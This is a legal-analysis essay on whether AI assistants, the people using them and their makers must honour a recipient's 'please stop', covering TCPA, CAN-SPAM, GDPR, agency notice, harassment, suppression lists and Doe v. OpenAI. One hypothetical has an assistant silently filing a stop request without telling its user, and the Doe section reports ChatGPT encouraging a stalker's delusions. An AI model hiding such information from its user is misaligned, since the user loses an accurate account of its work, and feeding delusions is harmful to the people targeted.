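Under the US Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) and the rules of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces it, a telemarketer must keep its own list of people who have asked it not to call. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Act. A caller who uses one generally needs the person's prior consent, which the person can withdraw in any reasonable way. So Dana would have more duties if her assistant called Ravi in a synthetic voice than if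 she called him herself.

A text written by AI involves no voice, and an assistant that picks Ravi from Dana's contacts is not an autodialer as the Supreme Court defined the term in 2021. That leaves the ordinary telemarketing rules, which became less certain in June 2025, when the Supreme Court decided that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. Trial courts have since disagreed about whether the do-not-call provisions cover texts.

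The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, the federal law on commercial email, has no minimum number of messages and no exception for mail that an AI writes, so it covers any of Dana's follow-ups whose main purpose is to promote her offer. Each of those emails must include a way to opt out, and she has ten business days to act on a request made that way. If the email invited people to opt out by replying, Ravi's reply counts. If it offered no way to opt out, his "please stop" may not legally require her to stop, but Dana has already broken the Act by not including one. Ravi can't sue her under the Act, since only public authorities and internet providers can enforce it.

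The Act might also apply to the assistant's maker. It covers anyone who originates or transmits a commercial email, but exempts "routine conveyance", meaning the automatic handling of a message when someone else has chosen the recipients or supplied the addresses. If Dana supplied the spreadsheet, the maker can argue that it only transmitted her email. The argument is weaker if the assistant decided whom to email or found a new address for Ravi on the web. Congress wrote the exemption with mail servers in mind, and whether it covers software that picks the recipients is an open question.

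Ravi's position is strongest in Europe. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it give people an absolute right to stop a business using their data for direct marketing. According to the ICO's *Right to object*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, an objection needs no set wording, can be spoken or written, and is valid if the person makes it to any part of the organisation. A British business therefore can't ignore "STOP PLEASE" just because Twilio's software treats it as an ordinary message. The ICO warns that any employee could receive a valid objection, and suggests that staff who deal with the public may need training to recognise one. In Dana's business, the assistant now does that job. (The ICO is reviewing the guidance after a change in the law in June 2025.)

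Regulators have so far not accepted that an agent's independence relieves anyone of these duties. In a January 2026 report, the ICO wrote that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of agents they "develop, deploy or integrate". The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the same report as saying that AI agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". Spain's regulator reached a similar view in a guide published in February, according to *AEPD Warns on Agentic AI* (2026), a digest of press coverage.

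These statements cover both Dana's business, which deploys the assistant, and the company that developed it, but they don't divide the work between the two. The ICO lists the difficulty of settling those roles among the new risks of AI agents. Inside Privacy notes that the ICO also said the January report was not guidance.

### If Dana is writing as a private person

Suppose instead that Dana was offering a place on a walking holiday, and Ravi is an old friend who is tired of hearing about it. The marketing rules no longer apply, but one part of the TCPA still might, because its consent requirement for artificial voices covers calls to mobile phones whether or not the caller is selling anything. Dana's assistant would need Ravi's consent to call his mobile in a synthetic voice, but it wouldn't need his consent to email him every morning.

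The GDPR usually does not apply either, because it exempts individuals engaged in a "purely personal or household activity". Its preamble gives correspondence and keeping addresses as examples, provided they have no connection with professional or commercial activity.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In 2003 it denied the exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer who had put colleagues' names and phone numbers on a public website. In 2014 it did the same to František Ryneš, a Czech householder whose security camera also filmed the street. A 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland is closer to Dana's. Members went from door to door and took notes on the people they met. The court held that this was not purely personal, because preaching to strangers reaches outside the members' private lives. The congregations also kept suppression lists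 of people who had asked them not to visit.

By that reasoning, Dana's emails to a friend about a holiday are exempt. If her assistant wrote to two hundred strangers to gather support for a campaign, those messages probably would not be exempt, even though she had nothing to sell.

The exemption protects only Dana. According to its preamble, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for other people's household activities. Such a company's obligations to Ravi depend on whether it is a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, or a *processor*, which handles data on a controller's behalf. OpenAI's European privacy policy names its Irish subsidiary as the controller for consumer ChatGPT accounts.

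The Finnish case supports treating an assistant company as a controller of its memory system. The court found that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be a controller jointly with its members, even if it never saw their notes, because it organised and encouraged the preaching. An assistant company is more closely connected to the note about Ravi because it designed the memory, stores the entry and often selects what to save. But the company didn't decide that anyone should invite Ravi on holiday, so it is harder to call it the controller of the email itself.

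If the company is a controller, Ravi can object to it directly, but his right isn't absolute because the company isn't marketing to him. He has to give reasons based on his own situation, and the ICO's guidance allows the company to refuse if it has compelling grounds that override his interests. Distress would strengthen his case. The right also concerns only the company's use of his data. If the company responded by deleting everything it held about him, it might delete the record of his refusal too, leaving Dana's assistant free to write to him again.

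It is also doubtful whether Ravi's reply to the assistant counts as an objection to the company. The ICO recognises objections made to any part of an organisation, but its examples involve employees. Dana's assistant runs on the company's servers but writes on Dana's behalf. Ravi would do better to contact the company directly.

### Telling the assistant and telling Dana

In the original story, the assistant told Dana about Ravi's reply, so she knew before she deleted anything. The case is harder if the assistant reads the reply, saves a note and never mentions it to her. If the note then disappears in a general clear-out, Dana can truthfully say that nobody told her.

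If the assistant is a human secretary, a request made to the secretary can count as made to the employer. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that US courts often follow, sets out two rules. A notification given to an agent counts as notice to the *principal*, the person the agent acts for, if the agent has authority to receive it or reasonably appears to. Facts that the agent knows also count as known to the principal if they matter to the agent's work. Without these rules, people could avoid receiving notice by having someone else open their post.

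Ravi gives notice when his message arrives. If the secretary then loses the letter, or Dana burns it, he has still given notice. By the same reasoning, deleting the assistant's note does not undo the notice. A business that wipes its assistant's memory may therefore still have a duty to leave Ravi alone, without the record it needs to comply. The rules would not cover a refusal sent to an agent that only orders Dana's groceries, because that agent would have no evident authority to receive the refusal, and the refusal would have nothing to do with its work.

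The Restatement does not extend these rules to software, because an agent has to be a person and it treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. But Ravi may not need an agent. If his email reaches Dana's own account, he has delivered it to her, just as if he had put a letter through her door. Similarly, under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted for electronic business dealings, someone can receive an electronic record even if no individual is aware of it. The same reasoning could cover an address that belongs to the assistant, if Dana presented it as the way to reply to her.

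Receiving a message is still different from knowing what it contained, and courts have little experience of deciding what software "knows". In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades made by computer programs, Singapore's highest court looked to the knowledge of the programmer who had written one of them. It could do so because the program followed fixed rules. The same approach would not help with Dana's assistant, because the engineers who trained it have never heard of Ravi.

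*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues for holding the people and companies that build and use AI to objective standards of conduct, which avoids the search for a state of mind. A court would ask whether Dana took reasonable care to find out about refusals, and whether the company designed an assistant that reports them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) uses agency law to identify problems with delegating work to AI, including agents that have information their users lack. An assistant that silently files Ravi's reply creates that problem.

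Dana's business will therefore struggle to deny that it was told where the law requires only that Ravi tell it to stop, as with an objection to marketing. But if a penalty depends on what Dana herself knew, the assistant's failure to tell her about the request may be a defence.

### When another message is itself unlawful

A private person has no general duty to obey a request to stop, but harassment law limits how far she can ignore it. In England and Wales, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 prohibits a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the person knows or ought to know that it does. A course of conduct against one victim must involve conduct on at least two occasions. Two cheerful emails about a walking holiday would fall well short of harassment. If Dana sent forty, Ravi's "please stop" would be important evidence of what a reasonable person in her position should have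 realised.

Automating messages does little to excuse the person responsible for them. In *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), the company had spent months sending a former customer bills for money she didn't owe and threats to cut off her gas, despite her complaints. When she sued for harassment, the company asked the court to throw out her claim, arguing among other things that a computer had generated the letters. The Court of Appeal refused, because people had programmed the computer and entered the information. The ruling only allowed her claim to proceed, but its reasoning would apply easily to a user who leaves an assistant sending follow-ups.

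American harassment laws vary by state, and many require proof that the sender meant to harass or alarm someone. Constitutional protection of speech limits these laws further. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent a musician hundreds of Facebook messages and opened new accounts whenever she blocked him. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not been required to show that he was at least reckless about whether his messages would seem threatening. An earlier request to stop could help prove recklessness, but only if the sender knew about it, so it would matter that the assistant had never told Dana.

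A no-contact order removes much of the doubt about who is bound. A judge orders a named person not to contact another, typically by any means, directly or indirectly, so an email from Dana's assistant would breach the order, just as a message passed through a friend would. The court keeps the record, and Dana can't delete it. Criminal penalties usually require a deliberate breach, so she might have a defence if she had forgotten that Ravi was on the list she gave her assistant, though a judge might reasonably say she should have checked it.

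The order binds Dana but doesn't automatically bind the company that makes her assistant. However, American courts can enforce an injunction against others who know of it and actively help someone break it. Ravi would therefore have good reason to send the company a copy, though whether running an automated assistant counts as active help is untested.

### Doe v. OpenAI

In April 2026, a San Francisco woman using the name Jane Doe asked a court to make OpenAI act against a user who was stalking her. Her allegations appear in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which her lawyers drafted without access to the man's chat logs. They relied on material he had sent her, including emails to OpenAI that he had blind-copied to her.

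According to Doe, her former boyfriend became convinced that he had cured sleep apnea, and ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, encouraged him. He also used it to produce dozens of pseudo-clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. One gave him an "integrity score" of 96 percent and her 26 percent.

Doe alleges that OpenAI had three warnings about the man who was stalking her. On 28 August 2025 its automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut it down. OpenAI rejected his appeal that day, then restored the account the next day and apologised. He later emailed its Trust and Safety team a link to a report that named Doe in full, and told them that his access was "a matter of life or death". The team had answered an earlier message by telling him to check that he was logged into the right account. On 13 November Doe herself wrote to OpenAI,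 identified him as her stalker and asked it to ban him permanently. A support worker called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. Threatening voicemails followed, and on 6 January he texted her "Who is going to kill you?" Police arrested him later that month on charges of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

The November warning is the most persuasive of the three because Doe named the man to OpenAI and described what he was doing. Her account of the August decision is less well supported. Her lawyers suggest that the employee who restored the account could see a chat titled "Violence list expansion". But their evidence for that title is a screenshot from about 25 September, and they later cite it as a sign that he was becoming more dangerous after he regained access. Another title, "Fetal suffocation calculation", sounds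 like a plan for violence, but the law professor Eugene Volokh thinks it probably refers to the man's theory about sleep apnea in pregnancy.

On 8 April 2026, a criminal court ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to a mental health facility. Doe sued the next day. In Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), her lawyers asked the court to keep him off OpenAI's products and make the company hand over his chat logs. They also asked that OpenAI tell Doe if he tried to return, and warn the police and other potential victims of any threats it found. OpenAI agreed to suspend his accounts and take steps against new ones, but not to the other requests.

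Judge Harold Kahn issued a temporary restraining order on 13 April. *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that OpenAI was required to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give the logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. OpenAI said it was first informed of the situation on 8 April and suspended the account that day. That is hard to reconcile with the reply Doe says she received in November.

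The suspension was already in place, so the judge's order mainly prevented OpenAI from reversing it. The logs were a larger gain, because OpenAI had not agreed to provide them. A court can make a company hand over only the records it still has, so little might have been left if a user had deleted his chats months earlier.

The restraining order didn't settle whether OpenAI owed Doe a duty of care. Edelson PC bases the claim that it did on a California rule against exposing someone to an unreasonable risk of harm from another person's foreseeable conduct. It is unclear whether the court extended the suspension on 6 May. OpenAI has since contested similar claims elsewhere. In October, it asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting, arguing that chatbots are not liable for criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party'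 Crime*). In November, it argued in suits over a Canadian shooting that it shouldn't have to warn the authorities of threats as psychotherapists must (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

Doe's case shows that someone without an account can put a service on notice and quickly get a court to impose temporary obligations on it. She also wants lasting changes that would protect other outsiders, including a ban on diagnostic psychological reports about identifiable people, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*.

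The case did not concern an opt-out record, since the man sent the messages himself and Doe wasn't asking an assistant to stop emailing her. A send-time check inside ChatGPT would not have stopped his voicemails or texts. Her claim also rests on threats and stalking, so it gives limited support to someone like Ravi, who merely finds an offer tiresome.

The man was also not a party to the case. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh objects that the court restricted the man's access to a means of communication without hearing him. At the hearing, OpenAI argued on free-speech grounds that a ban on using ChatGPT for any purpose was too broad. Volokh accepts that OpenAI could have closed the account voluntarily without raising any constitutional issue.

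A stop request is a much smaller demand. In *Rowan v. U.S. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders have the Post Office order a mailer to stop writing to them and remove their address from its lists. The law formally concerned sexually provocative advertisements, but it let householders decide what counted. The court held that a mailer's right to communicate ends at the mailbox of someone who doesn't want to hear from it. A similar order about Ravi would stop Dana's assistant from writing to him but leave her free to use it for everything else.

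## Whether deletion rights reach a record of refusal

Suppose Ravi asks Dana's business to delete everything it holds about him, and it erases his address, his emails and his request that it stop writing to him. A month later, Dana imports an old address book from her phone or buys a list of possible customers, and Ravi is on it. Because the business deleted the only record of his request, as he asked, her software treats him as a new contact and the business is likely to write to him again.

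The ICO gives an example in its guidance on direct marketing. Someone who is not on the Telephone Preference Service tells a company not to call again, and the company deletes the number. A few months later, the company buys a list that has been screened against that register. The same number is on the list, so the company calls it. The second call is unlawful because the person had already refused, and a suppression list would have prevented it.

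An AI assistant might get Ravi's address without a purchased list, by finding it in an old thread or working it out from his name and the format his employer uses. In October 2026 France's data protection regulator published guidance on when organisations may infer work addresses this way for purposes such as marketing to businesses, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

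Restoring a back-up can also bring back a person's deleted data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addresses this in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Thirty-two authorities investigated how organisations handle erasure, and 764 organisations answered their questions. Half of the authorities had concerns about back-ups. The EDPB accepts that editing a back-up is sometimes unwise, but it expects organisations to keep track of erasure requests and reapply them to any system they restore. They can't do that without some record of what they deleted.

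### How often people reappear

There are few good measurements. The closest evidence comes from people-search sites, which compile profiles of private individuals from public records and other sources. This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the complaints about these sites.

For Consumer Reports' *Data Defense*, researchers recruited 32 volunteers in California and New York in 2023. They signed 28 of them up to one of seven paid removal services and opted the other four out by hand. They then checked 13 people-search sites after one week, one month and four months. The 28 people began with 332 profiles, and 117 of these (35 percent) had gone after four months. The services' success rates ranged from 4 to 68 percent. Opting out by hand removed 33 of 47 profiles, or 70 percent. (The text mentions three more manual removals after a month, but the study's own totals leave no room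 for them.)

The researchers stopped checking a profile once it had disappeared, so the study can't show how many came back. Someone who worked on it said in the Privacy Guides forum thread *Consumer Reports* that this was because time and money were short and because, in the team's experience, profiles do return but mostly stay deleted over a period of that length.

In *What to Expect When You're Accessing*, Take, Young and colleagues checked whether removed profiles came back. Four of the researchers searched for themselves on 20 sites, had their profiles removed where they could, and found two months later that none had returned. That is reassuring, but a test of four people over two months can't rule out much. Results may be worse over a longer period. Take, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 people for *It Feels Like Whack-a-mole*, and some reported that information came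 back after removal.

Spokeo, PeekYou, Nuwber and BeenVerified all warned that a removed profile might reappear if they obtained the data from another source. Only BeenVerified stated that it would keep some information to prevent a new listing. When one of the researchers later asked BeenVerified for a copy of their data, the company replied that it no longer had the data but gave the date of the removal, so it had almost certainly kept some record.

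This evidence shows that deleting one copy of a record leaves many others, but it doesn't establish how often deleted people reappear. After four months, 215 of the 332 profiles in the Consumer Reports test were still online. In *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*, He, Snyder and colleagues (2025) followed 71 customers of four removal services and found that, on average, the services had cleared 48.2 percent of each person's records after 30 days. That figure may overstate removals, because it counts records that a service failed to find as well as those it removed.

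Dana's business can therefore erase its own copy of Ravi's address while other companies go on selling it, and one import is enough to undo the deletion. He and colleagues also asked 25 participants to check the records that the services had found for them, and only 41.1 percent of those records were definitely about the right person. A suppression list would have the same problem, because a business that recognised Ravi by name alone would sometimes block a stranger.

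### Erasure and objection in European law

Whether a sender may keep Ravi's refusal after deleting everything else depends mainly on three articles of the GDPR.

Under Article 5's principle of *data minimisation*, an organisation may hold only the personal data "necessary in relation to the purposes for which they are processed". Under *storage limitation*, it may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. Whether a business may keep Ravi's address after he has refused therefore depends on what the address is for. The business no longer needs it to sell to him, but does need it, and nothing else, to avoid selling to him.

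Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on any of six grounds. Two of these are that the organisation no longer needs the data for its purpose and that the person has successfully objected to its use. The right has five exceptions, including complying with a legal obligation and defending legal claims.

Article 21 contains the right to object. After a person objects to direct marketing, a sender may no longer process their data "for such purposes". This wording prohibits using Ravi's address to market to him, but it does not rule out using the address to prevent such marketing.

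The ICO interprets the UK's version this way. It says that "keeping a suppression list isn't for direct marketing purposes", because the sender keeps the list to comply with people's objections. In its view, senders should therefore suppress someone's details instead of deleting them. They must hold only the minimum and mark it clearly, so that nobody uses it for marketing by mistake. The ICO distinguishes this from a *screening list* of people whom a company leaves out of a campaign because they don't fit it, since screening is itself marketing. If Dana's assistant added Ravi to a general list of poor prospects, her business could no longer argue that it was only respecting his wishes.

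This position has a weak point, because Article 17's exception applies only when a legal obligation requires the processing, and the ICO concedes that the law doesn't require anyone to use a suppression list. A sender could in theory honour every objection by never importing another contact, but few businesses could work like that, so a court might well accept that the list is necessary. The sender can also argue more simply that it still needs the data to leave Ravi alone, so the "no longer necessary" ground for erasure doesn't apply.

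If Dana is writing as a private person, the assistant company can't rely on marketing law to justify its record. It would probably have to rely on *legitimate interests*, a legal basis that requires weighing the reasons for using data against the interests of the people concerned. Those reasons can include a third party's interests, such as Ravi's wish to be left alone. The company would have to do this weighing properly. The EDPB reports that some organisations apply the exceptions to erasure automatically, without assessing the individual request, and recommends that they document their reasons for refusing a request.

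#### The proposed amendment

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus but has not adopted them. National governments agreed on their negotiating position in the Council of the EU on 21 October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree on theirs.

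Two of the Council's changes could affect Ravi. One is a new Article 25a, described in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), under which the same coded data could be personal data for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. That might make it easier to share a coded list of refusals. Lewis Silkin writes that the definition of personal data stays the same, but critics quoted in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) say the change narrows it.

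The Paypers also reports that a new Article 88bis would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, including data about people who were never their customers. The Council's text refers to the right to object as a safeguard, but critics reply that this right applies with or without the clause. If the clause became law, someone like Ravi would depend more on objecting, and the company would need some way to record his objection.

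### The man who left the Church

A case now before the EU's Court of Justice concerns another organisation that wants to keep a record to avoid doing something twice. The Pillar's *EU bishops’ conferences await ruling on erasing baptismal entries* reports that in March 2021 someone asked the Diocese of Ghent to delete all their data, including their entry in the baptismal register. The diocese drew two diagonal lines across the entry and noted that the person had "left the Church", but the details remained legible. Belgium's data protection authority ordered the diocese to comply with the original request, the diocese appealed, and a Brussels court referred the question to the Court of Justice.

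The diocese argued that it needed the entry to prevent a second baptism, because Catholics can be baptised only once. On 1 October 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the Court, disagreed that this settles the matter. In Medina's opinion, people who object may in principle have their data erased unless the Church shows compelling grounds that override their interests, and national courts must decide this case by case. Where erasure is due, the Church would have to conceal whatever identifies the person but could keep the fact that a baptism took place. Crossing out a name is not enough if it remains readable. Europa Press' *La Abogada General de la UE considera que los ciudadanos tienen derecho* adds that the Church might still keep identifiable entries for historical research or archiving in the public interest, under strict conditions.

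The Court need not follow the opinion, and its judgment may not come until early 2027. If the Court does follow it, a sender could not satisfy an erasure request by marking Ravi's full customer file "do not contact" and would have to delete the rest of the file. The case less clearly threatens a bare suppression list, because the list exists to carry out Ravi's wishes, whereas the diocese is keeping its entry against the person's wishes.

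### Deletion laws in American states

Under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a business that receives deletion requests "may maintain a confidential record" of them to prevent the sale of the requesters' data, to comply with the law, or for other purposes the Act allows. The Act's regulations require businesses to keep records of requests for at least 24 months, and explicitly let them keep a record to ensure that someone's information "remains deleted".

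Some states, including Virginia and Connecticut, have a rule for data that a business got from someone other than the person it describes, such as by buying a list. When that person asks for deletion, the business may keep a record of the request and "the minimum data necessary" to make sure the rest stays deleted, as long as it uses what it keeps for no other purpose.

All these provisions concern people who asked for deletion, but Ravi wrote only "please stop". A business that kept a record of his refusal might do better to rely on the separate exceptions for complying with other laws, such as the federal duty to honour an email opt-out. The state laws also apply mainly to large businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, so they are likely to cover the company that makes Dana's assistant but not Dana.

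### One record about two people

Most of these rules assume that a piece of data concerns one person, but "Ravi asked Dana to stop on 3 March" concerns two. In *Nowak* (2017), where an Irish trainee accountant wanted to see his failed exam script, the Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments were personal data about both the candidate and the examiner. By the same reasoning, Dana and Ravi each have rights over the record of his refusal.

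The GDPR doesn't rank Dana's and Ravi's rights. California's Act comes closer. Under it, a request to see, correct or delete data does not extend to information that "belongs to" another person or that the business "maintains on behalf of" that person. If a service keeps an opt-out record on Ravi's behalf, Dana's deletion request arguably doesn't reach it. But the service keeps the note in Dana's assistant's memory for her, so Ravi's request arguably doesn't reach that note. Where the company stores a sentence could therefore determine which of them has no control over it. How a court would apply this to an AI assistant is untested.

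In the four cases that follow, the company keeps an opt-out record separately from Dana's memory, and European law applies unless stated otherwise.

#### Dana asks for erasure of all her data

Dana keeps her account but tells the company to erase everything it holds about her. The company should delete the note in her assistant's memory, because it stored the note to serve her and she no longer wants it.

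The company can argue that it still needs the separate record to respect Ravi's refusal. If it relies on legitimate interests, Dana has the same qualified right to object as Ravi, so the company would need compelling grounds to refuse her. Ravi's interest in being left alone is plausibly such a ground, and the company's case would be stronger if it removed anything it doesn't need, such as what Dana said about him. If Dana's emails are marketing, the duty to respect Ravi's objection also supports keeping the record, though that duty falls primarily on her business.

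It is uncertain whether an outsider's wish to avoid a few unwanted emails is compelling enough to override a user's deletion request. The company would have a stronger case for keeping the record if Ravi had described harassment, or if either of them had begun a legal claim in which the refusal was evidence.

#### Ravi asks for erasure of the record itself

People who are angry about unwanted email often demand that the sender stop writing and delete all their data. In an ICO example, a customer asks for both, and the company erases everything except a small entry on its suppression list. The ICO's view is that this respects the customer's right, and that there is "no automatic right" to have the entry deleted as well.

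This is sensible if Ravi hasn't considered what full deletion would do. It is harder to defend if he understands that deletion may lead to another email and still wants the entry gone, perhaps because he is more afraid of a leak than of Dana. Under the ICO's reasoning, the absolute right to stop marketing doesn't cover the list, but he could still make an ordinary objection based on his situation. The ICO counts storage as a use of data, so if that objection succeeded, the company would normally have to erase the entry.

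The company would then need compelling grounds to keep a record that protects Ravi but that he wants erased. It might cite the risk of unlawfully marketing to him after the next import. Medina's opinion suggests that a national court would have to weigh such grounds against Ravi's reasons, not assume that they prevail. In the baptism case, bishops also object that erasing an entry affects the priest, parents and godparents it names, according to The Pillar's *EU bishops*. Dana could try the same argument, but she would struggle to explain what she loses if the company erases the record that Ravi refused her.

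A company can avoid most of these disputes by asking the person who requests deletion whether they want the record of their refusal kept or erased. The EDPB lists warning people about the consequences of permanent deletion as good practice. The company could explain that it will keep their address only to block messages, and erase that too if they insist.

#### Dana closes her account

Closing an account is not a request for erasure, so if Dana only closes her account, she hasn't asked the company to erase the opt-out record. The EDPB found organisations that confused account closure with erasure by letting people delete a profile while keeping their data in internal systems.

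Storage limitation still applies. Once Dana has no account, her assistant sends no messages to check against the record. The company could justify keeping the record only to recognise her if she returned, since otherwise she could clear every refusal by closing one account and opening another. But it would then have to keep an email address or some other identifier for her and every other former customer whom anyone had ever refused, and most of them will never come back.

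For a business account, the company often handles the client's data as a processor. Under Article 28, a processor must delete or return the data when the service ends, as the client chooses, unless the law requires it to keep them. The company would therefore have to delete or return a refusal it had recorded only on the client's instructions. To keep it, the company would have to be a controller of that record, with its own lawful reason for holding it. No regulator appears to have ruled on whether preventing a former client's assistant from writing to someone is a sufficient reason.

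#### Dana asks for a copy of her data

Article 15 entitles Dana to a copy of her personal data, and the record is partly about her. However, the copy must not "adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others". The preamble adds that this limit should not lead an organisation to withhold all the information, so the company may have to remove some details and disclose the rest.

Showing Dana the record usually reveals nothing new, because Ravi sent his refusal to her assistant, the assistant told her about it, and his email may still be in her mailbox. Seeing the record also lets her check that it is accurate.

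Disclosure is riskier if Ravi complained to the company directly. He may have asked it to block Dana without telling her, perhaps because he was afraid of how she would react. British law generally lets an organisation withhold information that identifies another person unless that person consents or disclosure is reasonable without consent. Any duty of confidentiality counts in deciding what is reasonable. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that he could learn when and why they had looked, but not their names unless he needed them to exercise his rights, and even then the employees' rights had to be taken into account.

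A company could follow that approach and tell Dana that it holds a block affecting her messages without naming Ravi. She could still guess that it was Ravi if she asked her assistant to email him and the service rejected the email. A service that promised Ravi confidentiality would have to design its error messages as carefully as its replies to access requests.

The Digital Omnibus probably wouldn't resolve this. Lewis Silkin says the Council wants to let organisations refuse access requests that show "an abusive intention", and gives the example of many near-identical requests sent only to cause harm. Dana might send one polite request and still want to find out who had complained about her.

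### Deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep

A court can also override a user's deletion because of a lawsuit the user is not part of. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. The New York Times and other news organisations were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to know whether deleted chats contained an unusual share of the evidence. The order covered "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*.

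Within days, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider the order. Wang refused because it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, also declined to change the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

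The order also covered everyone who had deleted a chat for another reason. Willison (2025), in *5th June 2025*, called this "very worrying" and noted that it applied to supposedly temporary chats and to the output of paying business customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days. OpenAI described the order as an overreach. One ChatGPT user tried to join the case, arguing that the order amounted to mass surveillance, but Wang refused the request.

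The two sides agreed to end the general duty, and the court approved the agreement on 9 October 2025. From 26 September, OpenAI no longer had to preserve newly deleted chats. It still had to keep what it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) adds that the company would also keep preserving the output of accounts the parties had agreed on. OpenAI (2025) said it would store the remaining data from April to September securely, let only a small legal and security team see it, and use it solely to meet legal obligations.

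If Dana had been an American user who deleted the chat about Ravi's refusal that June, OpenAI would probably have kept a copy. The copy would not have helped Ravi, because Dana's assistant couldn't read it and OpenAI couldn't use it to block an email. The order undermines any claim that users' deletions must always be final. But it preserved the entire conversations of millions of people because a few might be relevant to a lawsuit, and critics objected largely to that breadth. They would have much less to object to if a service kept only Ravi's address and the date of his refusal and erased the rest of the conversation.

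## How little information the record needs

A service can block a message to Ravi if it recognises his address, even if it doesn't know who he is or why he is tired of hearing from Dana. The suppression list at Dutch AI Agency holds more than that, including a reason and a pointer to the original email. A shorter record could have four fields: an identifier (the address or number to match), a channel such as email or text, a scope (whose messages to block) and a date.

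### What each field is for

Without an identifier, the service has nothing to check. The channel matters mainly for phone numbers, because a number can receive calls, texts and WhatsApp messages, and Ravi may object only to the calls. Without a scope, the service would have to guess whether he refused contact from Dana or from everybody. The service can block a message without a date, but it needs one to put refusals and consents in order, as Bird does. The day is usually precise enough.

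The service can leave out Ravi's reason, because the check works the same way without it. If he wrote that he was swamped until Easter, the service can store an end date and drop the explanation.

The text of Ravi's message is harder to leave out of the record, because someone would have to read it if Dana claimed that her assistant had misread a joke. But Ravi has a copy of the email, and so does Dana unless she deleted it. The record could instead hold the email's message ID, a code that mail software attaches to each email, so that either of them could produce the original and show that it is the right one.

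The person's name adds nothing to the record for email or phone, but it is useful for post, because several people may share a letterbox. *Respect privacy*, from the British trade body DMA, tells members to list the "names and contact details" of people who refuse, while another version of the DMA code asks for "the least amount" of data. *Processing DROP requests*, from California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, likewise tells data brokers to keep a suppression list with only the identifiers they need and to use it for nothing else.

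After these cuts, the record contains Ravi's email address, the word "email", Dana's account and the date 3 March. Anyone who opens the file can still tell that he asked her to leave him alone.

### Hashing, and why a phone number is easy to guess

A *hash function* is a fixed calculation that turns any input into a code of a set length. CalPrivacy's *DROP Technical and API Reference Documentation* (2026) gives an example in which SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns the phone number 4155559317 into a 44-character code beginning "vGM7y5n+". The same number always produces the same code, a number that differs by one digit produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to run the calculation backwards. A service can therefore store the code and delete the number. Before sending each text, it hashes the recipient's number and checks whether the result matches a stored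 code.

However, a thief who steals the list doesn't need to run the calculation backwards. In a North American number, the area code and the next three digits each have about 800 possible values, and the last four digits have 10,000. That makes

800 × 800 × 10,000 = 6.4 billion numbers.

A machine that computes a billion hashes a second can try every possible number in 6.4 seconds and match each code on the list to its number. There are too many possible email addresses to try them all, but a thief can hash the millions of addresses in a marketing list and look for matches.

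The recipient of a hashed list often already has the addresses. A staff post from the FTC, the US consumer regulator, describes the agency's case against BetterHelp, an online counselling company that sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing, and that Facebook learned who was seeking counselling and used this to target advertisements.

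### How California's DROP matches people

DROP, California's deletion platform, relies on plain hashes. Four of its six lists each hold one type of identifier: email addresses, phone numbers, mobile advertising IDs or connected TV IDs. Another list combines a person's name with their date of birth and ZIP code, and the last combines a name with a vehicle identification number.

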